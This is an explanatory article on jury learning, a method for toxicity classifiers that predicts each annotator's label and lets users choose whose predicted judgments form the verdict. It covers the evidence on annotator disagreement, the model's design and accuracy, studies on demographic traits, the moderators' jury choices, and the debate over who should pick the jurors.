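# Jury learning: choosing whose judgments a machine-learning model follows

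## Why majority labels hide disagreement, and what jury learning proposes

Jury learning is a method for building machine-learning classifiers for questions on which people disagree, such as whether an online comment is toxic. An ordinary classifier gives one answer on behalf of everyone who labeled its training data. A jury learning model predicts how each of those people would label a new item, and the user chooses whose predicted labels determine the output, and in what proportions. Gordon, Patel and colleagues introduced the method in *Jury Learning* (2022), presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They tested it on toxic comments and named medical diagnosis and misinformation as other tasks with the same problem.

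### From many labels to one

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and most classifiers learn from examples. Developers gather the items, say 100,000 comments, and pay several people, called annotators, to label each one. They then combine the labels on each comment into one aggregated label, usually by majority vote or averaging, and train a model to reproduce it from the text alone. They test the model on comments that were not in the training data, again using aggregated labels as the correct answers. Both the training and the test therefore leave out disagreement between annotators.

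Suppose five annotators rate a comment mocking people in wheelchairs on a scale from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Three give it 0. The other two, who use wheelchairs, give it 2. If any rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", the majority label is "not toxic" by three votes to two. The training data then doesn't record that two people objected, or that both use wheelchairs. Averaging the ratings instead gives 0.8, which none of the five chose. In his dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, Gordon (2023) calls the voice that aggregation produces an "aggregate pseudo-human".

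Majority voting can also make labels inconsistent. Different annotators usually label different items, so a phrase may count as hateful in one sentence and harmless in the next only because different people voted. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that this adds noise to the training data and discards the consistency of each annotator's own labels.

Training on all five ratings instead of the majority vote does not solve the problem by itself. A model whose only input is the comment has to give one answer for all five people, and training selects the answer with the smallest average error. If developers measure error as the distance from each rating, the best answer is the median, 0. If they square the distance, it is the mean, 0.8. A model that outputs a probability of "toxic" does best at 0.4, which counts as "not toxic" if the threshold is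 0.5. The three annotators outweigh the other two in each case. Gordon and colleagues note that the same holds across a whole dataset, where a model lowers its error most by predicting the largest group well. The people who happened to label the data therefore form an implicit jury that nobody chose.

### How much people disagree

Hiding disagreement would matter little if annotators rarely disagreed, or did so mostly through carelessness. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how much disagreement remains after careless errors are removed. Their main dataset contained 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each labeled by four to ten annotators.

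The usual measure of performance on this task is the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the classifier scores a random comment labeled toxic higher than a random comment labeled not toxic. Guessing gives an ROC AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The best published models on the Jigsaw task reached 0.95, which makes the problem look nearly solved.

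To separate opinion from error, the researchers defined a person's primary label as the label that person would give most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly. Let *p* be the chance that any given label differs from the primary one. On a yes-or-no question, someone asked twice will contradict themselves with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). The Jigsaw data include about 100,000 repeat ratings, so the researchers could measure *r* directly and solve for *p*. For comments with a split of about 60 to 40, *r* was 0.291, so *p* was about 0.18. An observed share *s* is then corrected to (*s* − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*), which always moves a comment toward its majority and turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35.

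Even after this allowance, the scores fell a long way. Gordon and colleagues imagined a classifier that always outputs the majority label, and so scores 1.0 on the ordinary test. Its ROC AUC was 0.73 when measured against the primary labels of individual annotators, and they treat that figure as the ceiling for the task. A real model, built on a popular design from a public competition, dropped from 0.973 to 0.726. The imaginary classifier's recall was 0.49, so even a model that always predicted the majority label would miss about half of all individual judgments that a comment is toxic.

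The exact ceiling is uncertain, since a second way of estimating *p* put it at 0.81. But the contrast with less contested tasks is hard to dismiss. The imaginary classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7 percent on deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses and 91.1 percent on recognizing objects in small photographs, but only 62.6 percent on judging the credibility of news articles.

These figures show how many people a single answer fails but give little information about who they are. Jury learning gets that information from a dataset by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), described in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They collected 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and had five annotators rate each one from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators were all US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small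 paid tasks. Most rated just 20 comments. The dataset records each annotator's gender, race, age, education, political affiliation, LGBTQ+ status, parenthood and view of religion, among other traits.

All five annotators gave the same rating on only 15 percent of comments. When Gordon and colleagues reduced the ratings to two classes, counting 1 or more as toxic, annotators disagreed 35.9 percent of the time. That rate would overstate disagreement in an ordinary stream of comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately favored contested material, drawing half of the dataset from the range of toxicity scores where a pilot survey had found the least agreement. It is a fairer guide to borderline cases, where the choice of annotators changes the outcome.

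Some of the disagreement is between groups. Holding other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a random comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ annotators as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for those who called it unimportant. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse as for those who had not, and 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed it as for those who had not. Men and women did not differ significantly. No single trait came close to determining how a person would rate a comment, which is a reason to model individuals and not just groups.

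### What developers could already do

By 2022, researchers had several ways of handling disagreement. One was to train a model to predict the whole distribution of labels, such as 60 percent of annotators calling a comment harmless and 40 percent calling it toxic. This shows disagreement that a single label hides, but a platform still has to remove the comment or leave it up, and the distribution doesn't show who the 40 percent are. A moderator may want to side with them if they are the people the comment attacks, but probably not if they are a random mix of readers.

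Davani and colleagues came closer with a model that predicted each annotator's label separately. Their best version processed the text in a shared component, followed by one small output layer per annotator, and took a majority vote only at the end. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labeled for hate speech by 18 people, it predicted the majority label better than a model trained on the majority label itself. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the majority-label model. Results on a second dataset, with 82 annotators labeling emotions, were mixed. The spread of the predicted labels also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did.

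Giving each annotator a separate output layer is hard to scale. The Gab annotators had labeled about 4,800 posts each on average, while most people in the Kumar dataset had labeled 20 comments, and Davani and colleagues warned that thousands of output layers might take too much computation to train. They suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) has since done this, with better results than either majority labels or individual models. Davani and colleagues also saw that separate outputs could serve communities with different values, but in their experiments every annotator kept an equal vote, so the largest group still decided.

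A community could instead collect its own dataset from annotators who resemble its members. This is expensive, but not always prohibitively so. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a session of 20 comments. At that rate, five ratings on each comment in their dataset would cost roughly $27,000, which a company could afford more easily than a volunteer forum. Gordon and colleagues' second objection seems stronger. Developers have to know in advance whose views are missing, and they can't learn this from a dataset of aggregated labels. They would also need to start again whenever the community or its norms changed.

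The most direct option was to let the affected people build the system. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations serving people in need. Twenty-three participants, including staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and a model learned each person's priorities from the answers. Participants could also write scoring rules by hand and choose whichever model represented them better. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system added up points under the Borda rule, which gives a first place among *m* options *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on.

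Nearly all participants thought that some groups should count for more. Averaging their proposals gave the staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. In a test on five months of past donations, Lee and colleagues found that the resulting algorithm spread food more evenly than human dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer trips. So people were willing to set explicit weights, and the weights were workable. But each participant attended several sessions of about an hour, and the models used only eight to ten factors, such as travel time and poverty rate. Free text has no such short list of factors, and a platform with millions of comments cannot interview thousands of annotators.

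### The same problem in language models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train on human preferences. They use people's choices between possible responses to train a reward model, which scores new responses. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores.

In the standard form, known as Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>, the difference between the two scores. The formula has no term for who the person is. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. The best fit scores the direct answer about 0.4 higher, and a language model trained for high scores will lean toward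 directness with everyone, including the 40 percent who preferred caveats.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators diverged on more than 30 percent of the examples in two preference datasets. Reward models favored one response about as strongly on these examples as on those where annotators agreed, even when the researchers trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice. Much of the divergence was a matter of taste, and response length played a part in roughly two-fifths of the cases they examined. Pooling a preference for short answers does less harm than pooling judgments about abuse, but it hides disagreement in the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the inability of one reward function to represent a diverse society as a limit on AI alignment, whatever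 the training method.

### Jury learning in outline

The 2022 paper is about classifiers; other researchers later extended the approach to reward models. Unlike earlier approaches, the paper's method models thousands of annotators from a few labels each and leaves the choice of which ones to follow until after training. The procedure has four steps.

1. Predict every annotator. Given a new comment, the model estimates the label that each person in the dataset would give it, using techniques from the recommender systems that predict how a viewer would rate a film. Nobody goes back to the annotators.
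2. Choose a jury composition. The user states how many seats go to which people or groups. For the comment about wheelchairs, a forum might reserve six of twelve seats for disabled annotators.
3. Sample juries. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, who become the jurors, and repeats the draw many times, since two disabled annotators may well disagree.
4. Combine the predicted labels. Each jury reaches a result by vote or by average, and the median jury supplies the verdict.

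With jury learning, the two objections to the wheelchair comment that the majority vote erased can change the output if the user gives people like those two annotators enough seats. The method needs a dataset that keeps individual labels and records any annotator trait the user wants to select by. Many datasets lack one or both. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), an analysis of the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, calls jury learning a promising next step but adds that the information recorded about HateXplain's annotators does not support it.

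## Predicting how each annotator would label a comment

Every later step of jury learning depends on the predictions for individual annotators. If the model predicts disabled annotators' labels badly, reserving six jury seats for them changes the verdict without representing their views. Gordon and colleagues therefore tested the individual predictions before they tested any jury. Other researchers have since tried similar predictions on more datasets and with newer models.

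### How the model works

Jury learning borrows from recommender systems, which can estimate a missing film rating from the viewer's ratings of other films and similar viewers' ratings of the same film. A moderation model lacks the second kind of information because it must judge comments that nobody in the dataset has rated. Recommender researchers call this the cold-start problem. The text is the only information available about a new comment, so the model must rely on how each annotator rated similar comments.

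The model represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups as lists of numbers called embeddings. The comment's embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets, which gives similar embeddings to comments with similar content. Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet further on Jigsaw's toxicity data to adapt it to the task.

Each annotator has an embedding of 32 numbers, which start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors in predicting that person's ratings. Twenty ratings per person is not much to learn from, so the model also has embeddings for groups, such as women or conservatives, learned from the ratings of everyone in the group. The group embeddings give a rough estimate for a person with few ratings, and the personal embedding captures how that person differs from the estimate.

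A Deep & Cross Network, a design from large-scale recommender systems, then turns the embeddings into one predicted rating. Adding up their separate effects would not be enough. An additive model can represent an annotator who rates everything one point higher than other people do, but not one who is stricter only about insults to disabled people. That requires multiplying features of the annotator by features of the comment, which is the job of the "cross" layers. In the standard version of the network, *x*<sub>0</sub> is all the embeddings joined end to end, and each layer computes

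*x*<sub>*l*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>0</sub> ⊙ (*W*<sub>*l*</sub>*x*<sub>*l*</sub> + *b*<sub>*l*</sub>) + *x*<sub>*l*</sub>

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and *W* and *b* are weights that the model learns. One layer yields products of two input features, and the three layers that Gordon and colleagues used yield products of up to four. The "deep" part of the network consists of three ordinary neural-network layers, which can fit patterns that such products express poorly.

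Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two epochs, or passes through the data, then froze BERTweet and trained the rest for another eight. More epochs brought no noticeable improvement. They froze BERTweet early because it already represents language well, and models of its type begin to memorize their training examples after a few epochs. The annotator embeddings, the group embeddings and the network that combines them start from random values, so they need longer training. The whole procedure ran on one machine with a single graphics card.

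### Accuracy on unseen comments

The test set had 5,000 comments that were not in the training data, rated 24,545 times by 11,262 people. Gordon and colleagues measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

A BERTweet baseline trained in the usual way, on aggregated labels, had an MAE of 0.90. That is a weak result, since Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report that always predicting the average rating gives an MAE of 1.045 on their own split of the same dataset.

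Without annotator embeddings, the jury learning model used only the text and group traits and reached 0.81. The full model reached 0.61. Group traits therefore account for 0.09 of the total improvement of 0.29, and individual identity accounts for 0.20, or about two thirds. Identity's share might have been larger if the researchers had added it before group traits, since a personal embedding can also capture what someone has in common with a group.

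Knowing who the annotator is helps a model predict labels even if people differ only in overall strictness. Gordon and colleagues mention that an earlier toxicity model became far more accurate for individuals once its developers added a fixed correction, up or down, for each annotator. They did not include a model of that kind in their own test, so the figure of 0.61 doesn't separate general strictness from objections to particular kinds of comment. This matters for juries because if annotators differed mainly in strictness, giving seats to a group would do little more than raise or lower the threshold for every comment.

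The improvement was uneven across groups, and largest where the ordinary classifier had done worst:

| Annotators | MAE, ordinary classifier | MAE, jury learning model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's error was 35 percent higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators. With jury learning, the difference was about 5 percent. Small groups did not have higher error, at least on these traits. In the table, error was lowest for the 424 Hispanic annotators.

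A jury's output on this scale is an average of several people's ratings, so Gordon and colleagues also tested averages. No comment had twelve ratings, but some had ten, so they treated each set of ten annotators as a jury. Across 550 such juries, the average of the model's ten predictions missed the average of the ten real ratings by 0.27. The ordinary classifier missed the aggregated labels by 0.41.

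Gordon and colleagues call this result surprising, because each jury was made up of the people who had labeled the comment, with no group deliberately favored. But the jury learning model received the identities of those ten people, while the ordinary classifier received only the comment. With only ten people, an unusually strict set moves the average, and only a model given their identities can allow for that. The comparison is fair to jury learning as people would use it, since the user chooses the jurors, but it isn't evidence that the model interprets comments better.

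If the model's errors for the ten people were independent, averaging the predictions should shrink an individual error of 0.61 to roughly 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The actual figure of 0.27 suggests that the ten predictions share some error, for instance because the model has misread the comment. Sampling more juries would not remove this shared error.

### Whether demographic traits help

The drop from 0.90 to 0.81 suggests that traits such as race and politics carry some information about how a person will rate a comment. Later results conflict on this point. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added layers for demographic groups to models that already predicted each annotator separately. This did not significantly improve predictions on toxic content. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average.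 In 2025 members of the same team fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on annotators' labels and demographic details. According to Xu and colleagues, this model predicted individuals better than text alone did, but the demographic details contributed nothing.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, using part of the same toxicity dataset. They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues looked at one trait at a time, and that a separate output layer for each annotator cannot learn much from 20 labels. Their own models combined all the recorded traits, including education, politics, age and religion. The best one made annotators' representations more similar when they agreed about a comment and less similar when they disagreed. It had an F1 score of 0.645 on individual toxicity labels, compared with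 0.486 for a model that used only the text. On a hate-speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.415.

These gaps overstate the value of the traits because the models also differed in training. The text-only model learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones, whereas the models with traits learned from individual labels. The gap also depends heavily on the component that turns text into numbers, which is Sentence-BERT in the main results. With two common alternatives, BERT and RoBERTa, the best model's lead over text alone fell to between 0.03 and 0.04 on toxicity and to about 0.01 on hate speech.

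Much of the conflict comes from differences in the models to which each team added traits. Zhang and Çöltekin used models that had no other information about the annotator, while Orlikowski and colleagues used models that already had each annotator's identity. Traits can be useful on their own but redundant once a model has that identity, which would also fit the 2022 results. *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification* (Tahaei and Bergler, 2025) also reports that conditioning on traits improved on standard classifiers for sexist content, especially where annotators disagreed most.

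Demographic traits alone predict a person's ratings poorly. When Xu and colleagues described each annotator's demographics to Llama 3.3 70B and asked for that person's toxicity rating, without any training on the data, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.927. Always predicting the average gives an MAE of 1.045, which is only a little worse.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. It uses three datasets in which people from different backgrounds judged whether texts were offensive or unsafe. The researchers prompted nine language models and trained four, with and without the annotators' traits. They scored the predictions against each individual's label, the average label of each demographic group, and the average label of everyone who had judged the item.

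The traits made almost no difference to predictions of individual annotators' labels. For the prompted models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive items, was 0.587 without traits and at most 0.589 with them. For the trained models, it fell slightly, from 0.583 to 0.580 or lower. Predictions of average labels improved more. Among prompted models, the mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for group averages, and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average of all annotators with the best method.

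Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by treating a person's label as the sum of the typical response to the item, a shift associated with the person's traits, and an individual remainder that the traits can't explain. When a model predicts the average of *n* people, the remainder contributes σ²/*n* to the expected squared error, where σ² is the remainder's variance. For one person, this contribution is much larger than that of the demographic shift. For twelve people, it is a twelfth of the size, while the shift common to a group doesn't shrink. The shifts are small. No single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in labels on the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was 63 to 71 percent.

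This is encouraging for jury learning, since a verdict is based on averages over jurors. But part of the improvement seems to have come from demographic profiles making the models less likely to predict that everyone agrees, whichever group the profile described, rather than from knowledge of groups. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to estimate what share of all annotators would find an item offensive, the models without a profile put it below 10 percent for 37.1 percent of items. The true share was below 10 percent for 16.8 percent of items. When the models were given a profile and asked to reason about it, their figure fell to 25.6 percent.

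In the 2022 model, traits matter more for choosing jurors than for predicting how they would label a comment. When a seat is reserved for women, the model predicts how the particular woman who fills it would label the comment, not how a typical woman would. The prediction for her differs from the ordinary classifier's mostly because of her own past ratings.

### New annotators and dissenting ones

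A model that relies on past ratings should do worse when it has none. Xu and colleagues may have run into this problem when they rebuilt jury learning with ModernBERT, a newer text model, and compared it with five other approaches on five datasets. These covered toxicity, offensiveness, politeness in emails, the safety of chatbot answers and the way doctors talk to patients. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity, the dataset on which Gordon and colleagues had reported their results.

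The way Xu and colleagues divided the data may be one cause. On the toxicity dataset, only 40 percent of annotators overlapped between training and test, compared with 85 to 92 percent on the others. New annotators in the test set all received the same random embedding, so the personal part of the input carried no information about them. In the 2022 test, by contrast, fewer than 5 percent of the dataset's comments were in the test set. If the rest were used for training, an annotator with 20 ratings would typically have had about 19 of them in the training set.

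The overlap is only a possible explanation. Xu and colleagues' own model, which sends each prediction through different sub-networks depending on the annotator's traits, used the same division of the data and had the lowest error on toxicity in every demographic category. They also changed jury learning's text model and layer sizes, and they acknowledge that they may have missed better settings for the models they tested. When they averaged the predictions for each comment, looking separately at annotators who had and had not appeared in training, their model performed about as well as the other leading models on toxicity. The weakness may therefore matter less for a jury's average than for individual predictions.

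Jury learning ordinarily avoids the problem because all its jurors come from the dataset, but the problem becomes serious when a community wants to add its own members. Language models offer an easier way to do that than retraining. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, an entry in a competition on predicting disagreement, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put up to ten of a person's earlier labels into the prompt and asked the model to label a new item as that person would. On sarcasm ratings, GPT-4o's average error was 17 percent of the scale's range, compared with 24 percent for always choosing the most frequent label. On judgments of whether two sentences were paraphrases, it was 13 percent, compared with 36 percent. On irony, GPT-4o barely beat this baseline, and two other models did worse than the baseline. The models often predicted that everyone would agree about items that looked simple but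 divided the annotators. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

Jury learning is meant to represent people whom the majority outvotes, and there is evidence that their labels are harder to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms ranged from simple averages to recommender-style models and the separate output layers of Davani and colleagues. The researchers calculated how often other people had labeled the same texts differently from each annotator, then tested whether annotators with more disagreement had larger prediction errors.

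Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the mean squared error by 0.025 times the square of the rating range (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), which is an increase of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. That is encouraging for a dataset in which most people labeled only 20 comments, but the result compares annotators within the same dataset and doesn't show that 20 labels are as good as 2,000.

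Jury learning was not among the 15 algorithms, and Lowmanstone and colleagues deliberately left out methods that use demographic traits. But like those algorithms, the 2022 model fills gaps in one person's ratings with information from other people, which should work least well for someone who resembles few others. Gordon and colleagues themselves warned that a recommender-like model can erase unusual views and give its users false confidence that those views count. They checked for this by comparing errors by race, gender and politics, but that comparison would not reveal a problem with people who dissent from their own group. If the model pulls such people's predicted labels toward the majority, a jury that includes them will look more united than the real people would be.

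The size of this effect is still uncertain. The study is correlational, and careless annotators disagree with others and are hard to predict, so carelessness rather than minority opinion may explain some of the effect. A direct test would sort the annotators in the 2022 test set by how often they disagree with others and compare the jury learning model's error across that range.

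## Composing a jury: the procedure and what moderators chose

Once the model can predict every annotator's label, the user has to decide whose predictions count. Gordon and colleagues built an interface for this with twelve empty seats, the usual number for a US jury. The method works with any number of seats, as long as the dataset has enough people to fill them.

### From seats to a verdict

The user describes who should fill each jury seat. A description can name one trait, such as being Black, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. The user can also pick a particular annotator. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator wants eight parents and six women among the twelve jurors.

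The system randomly draws 100 juries that fit the composition and averages the predicted ratings within each one. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. If the labels are yes or no, each jury takes a majority vote instead. For the comment about wheelchairs, suppose the model predicts a rating of 2 for every disabled annotator and 0 for everyone else. With six seats for disabled annotators and six for others, every jury averages 1.0, just enough to count as toxic. With five seats for disabled annotators, the average is 0.83 and the comment stays up.

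Real predictions vary within a group, so the juries often disagree, and the system reports what share of them ruled each way. Most juries can reach the same verdict even when a third of jurors dissent. In a sample output from Gordon and colleagues, 85 percent of juries call a comment toxic, while the one jury on display splits eight to four. If every juror independently had a two-in-three chance of voting "toxic", about 82 percent of twelve-person juries would have a majority for it. The interface also shows each juror's predicted label, past annotations and position within the range of their group, so users can see who dissented.

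Taking the median protects the verdict against a few badly predicted jurors. If 600 annotators are eligible for six seats, each sits on about one jury in 100. A 2-point error in predicting one annotator moves the average of a jury they sit on by only 0.17.

The median does not protect against errors that most jurors share. If the model misses the insult in a comment and predicts every disabled juror's rating half a point too low, each jury with six disabled jurors averages 0.25 points too low, and the verdict is too low by the same amount. The share of dissenting juries wouldn't reveal this error, because it measures how much the result depends on which jurors are drawn, assuming the predictions are correct.

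### Changing the composition

A forum may want different juries for different comments. In example code from Gordon and colleagues, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black annotators if it contains "#blm". The researchers compare this to academic peer review, where each paper gets reviewers who know its subject.

The rule that detects the topic also affects the outcome. A misogynistic tweet without the hashtag would get no extra women on its jury. A tweet with both hashtags would get six seats for women and none reserved for Black annotators, because the code stops at the first match. Gordon and colleagues suggest topic modeling or clustering instead, which could catch more comments than keywords, but users might find it harder to see why a comment went to a particular jury.

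The system can also find a counterfactual jury, which reverses the decision with the smallest change to the jury's composition. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.6 for members of group A and 1.5 for members of group B, and a mean above 1 counts as toxic. A jury with eight members from A and four from B averages 0.90, so the comment is not toxic. Replacing one member of A with one from B raises the mean to only 0.975, but replacing two raises it to 1.05 and reverses the decision.

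In general, let *p*<sub>*k*</sub> be the number of seats that group *k* has now, *q*<sub>*k*</sub> the number in the new jury, and *s*<sub>*k*</sub> the group's predicted rating. For a comment that the current jury finds non-toxic, the system solves this problem:

minimize Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*p*<sub>*k*</sub> − *q*<sub>*k*</sub>)²

subject to Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *q*<sub>*k*</sub> = 12 and (1/12) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *q*<sub>*k*</sub>*s*<sub>*k*</sub> > 1, where every *q*<sub>*k*</sub> is a whole number of at least 0.

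In the example, the answer's squared changes add up to 2² + 2² = 8. Because the formula squares each change, spreading changes over many groups can give a lower total, so the "smallest" change is not always the one that moves the fewest seats. Taking one seat from each of three groups and giving one to each of three others gives a total of only 6, although it moves three seats instead of two.

A counterfactual jury shows how sensitive a decision is to the jury's composition. If moving one seat reverses the decision, the choice of jury matters a great deal for that comment. If every group's predicted rating is below 1, no mix of those groups can reverse it. But the calculation gives each group a single rating, so it leaves out the variation within groups that the rest of the method preserves. Even if the average for six A and six B jurors is 1.05, many actual juries with that composition might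 fall below 1.

### What moderators chose

To see how people would use these choices, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 online moderators. Seventeen worked on Discord, five on Reddit and two on Twitch, with some overlap. In an online survey about a hypothetical platform, each moderator saw a sample of comments and composed a twelve-person jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The results cover 16 juries, because the researchers left out two whose moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

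The moderators' juries were very different from the implicit jury, the mix of annotators behind the ordinary classifier. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as large as in the implicit jury. Since the implicit jury was 74 percent White, non-White jurors held about nine of the twelve seats on average. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large, which was possible only because their implicit share was tiny. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly from those in the implicit jury.

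Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they were aiming for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may also have influenced their choices. It listed seven racial categories, and the average jury included 5.7 of them. Spreading twelve seats evenly over those categories produces a mostly non-White jury, whatever the community's racial makeup.

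Gordon and colleagues then ran the juries through their model and compared the verdicts with the decisions of an ordinary classifier. On average, 13.6 percent of decisions flipped between toxic and non-toxic, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across moderators. Flips were more common on divisive comments. Two annotators of the same comment disagreed 46.4 percent of the time when the decision flipped and 37.2 percent when it did not.

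It is unclear how much of the 13.6 percent came from the moderators' choices. The ordinary classifier was a separate model, so the comparison changed both the model and the jury. The two models would probably disagree on some comments even if the jury's composition matched the dataset's, especially on comments close to the threshold, which also tend to be divisive. A better control would use the same jury learning model to compare the moderators' juries with juries drawn at random from all annotators. The main paper reports no such test. But the variation across moderators suggests that jury composition had some effect, since the two models were the same for all of them.

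The study was also small, and all the moderators were under 35. They composed their juries before the researchers computed any verdicts, so the results don't show whether the moderators would have preferred the new decisions or changed their juries after seeing them. The researchers did ask the moderators in a survey how legitimate they found a jury algorithm compared with an ordinary one, and repeated the study with everyday platform users. They put both sets of results in supplementary materials, and the main paper gives no figures for either.

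Using the system on a real platform would answer some of these questions. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022), the team hoped to deploy it on platforms like Reddit and Discord. There seems to be no public account of a deployment since then. The closest later system may be *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), designed for Reddit. It predicts which cases moderators are likely to dispute and sends them to a panel of real moderators. The model only selects cases for the panel, so nobody has to trust its predictions of individual votes. The researchers tested it by having moderators think aloud as they used it.

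### Who should choose the jury

Gordon and colleagues defend leaving the choice of jurors to whoever deploys the classifier. They argue that every classifier follows somebody's labels, and that selecting those people deliberately is often better than accepting whoever happened to label the data and correcting the results later. They describe this as a form of procedural justice, meaning they defend the process but do not guarantee fair outcomes. They also want organizations to publish their jury compositions and let the public try other juries in the interface. Stakeholders could then object to a composition, much as a party in a US court can object when the other side removes jurors on impermissible grounds.

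Gordon and colleagues concede that the freedom to choose jurors allows abuse. A user can leave out a relevant group, and a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. A platform could also use the jury to avoid taking a position on policy or to escape blame for its decisions. They say that the organization remains responsible, but the method does not enforce this, and publishing the jury's composition is voluntary. The method also has no rule for choosing a jury well. The Stanford Daily reported that the team still hoped to develop an ethical framework for selecting juries.

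Another risk is that users will treat a group as if its members all think alike. The system models individuals and draws different ones for each jury, partly to prevent this. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which also predicts individual annotators' ratings, warns that such predictions can still lead to tokenism if they replace real people. It recommends using the predictions to help make data collection more diverse and participatory. The warning applies to jury learning because a user can add six women to a jury with a few clicks, without any woman in the community taking part.

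In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three answers to a more basic question, why a developer should defer to annotators at all. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, in which case the developer can overrule them freely. They may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, in which case their judgments give the developer a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the developer disagrees.

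Coyne places jury learning under the authority role because it is mainly about whose labels should decide. He argues that annotators can plausibly have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, like a "mini-legislature", and that the developer probably also has to agree to be bound by them. He considers authority incompatible with the first role, in which annotators are chosen for their agreement with the developer, because choosing them that way removes the independence that authority requires.

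Coyne does not apply these conditions to jury learning, but they seem to cause a problem for it. The system fills each seat at random from the annotators who fit its description, but the user writes the descriptions. A user who tries several compositions and keeps the one whose verdicts they like best is extending their own judgment while appearing to defer to a jury. In the moderators' study, three of the 16 justified giving a group more or less voice partly by whether its members would see as toxic what other groups found toxic. This comes close to choosing jurors for their expected votes. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer claims to defer to annotators but keeps control. His examples don't include jury learning, but Gordon and colleagues have much the same worry about platforms that evade blame.

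A platform could instead treat the jurors as a source of evidence. Coyne recommends this for offensiveness, where he thinks annotators should show what the community's standards are. That still calls for a jury that roughly represents the community, though a forum's members may differ greatly from the US population. He also discusses the view that people in the relevant position can best anticipate how something will harm them. On that view, a wide range of annotators matters more than proportional numbers. This would support extra seats for disabled annotators on the wheelchair comment, and it fits the reasoning of the seven moderators who cited a group's relevant experience or knowledge. But a platform that defends its jury this way is claiming that the jurors know something, and cannot also claim that the jury speaks for everyone.

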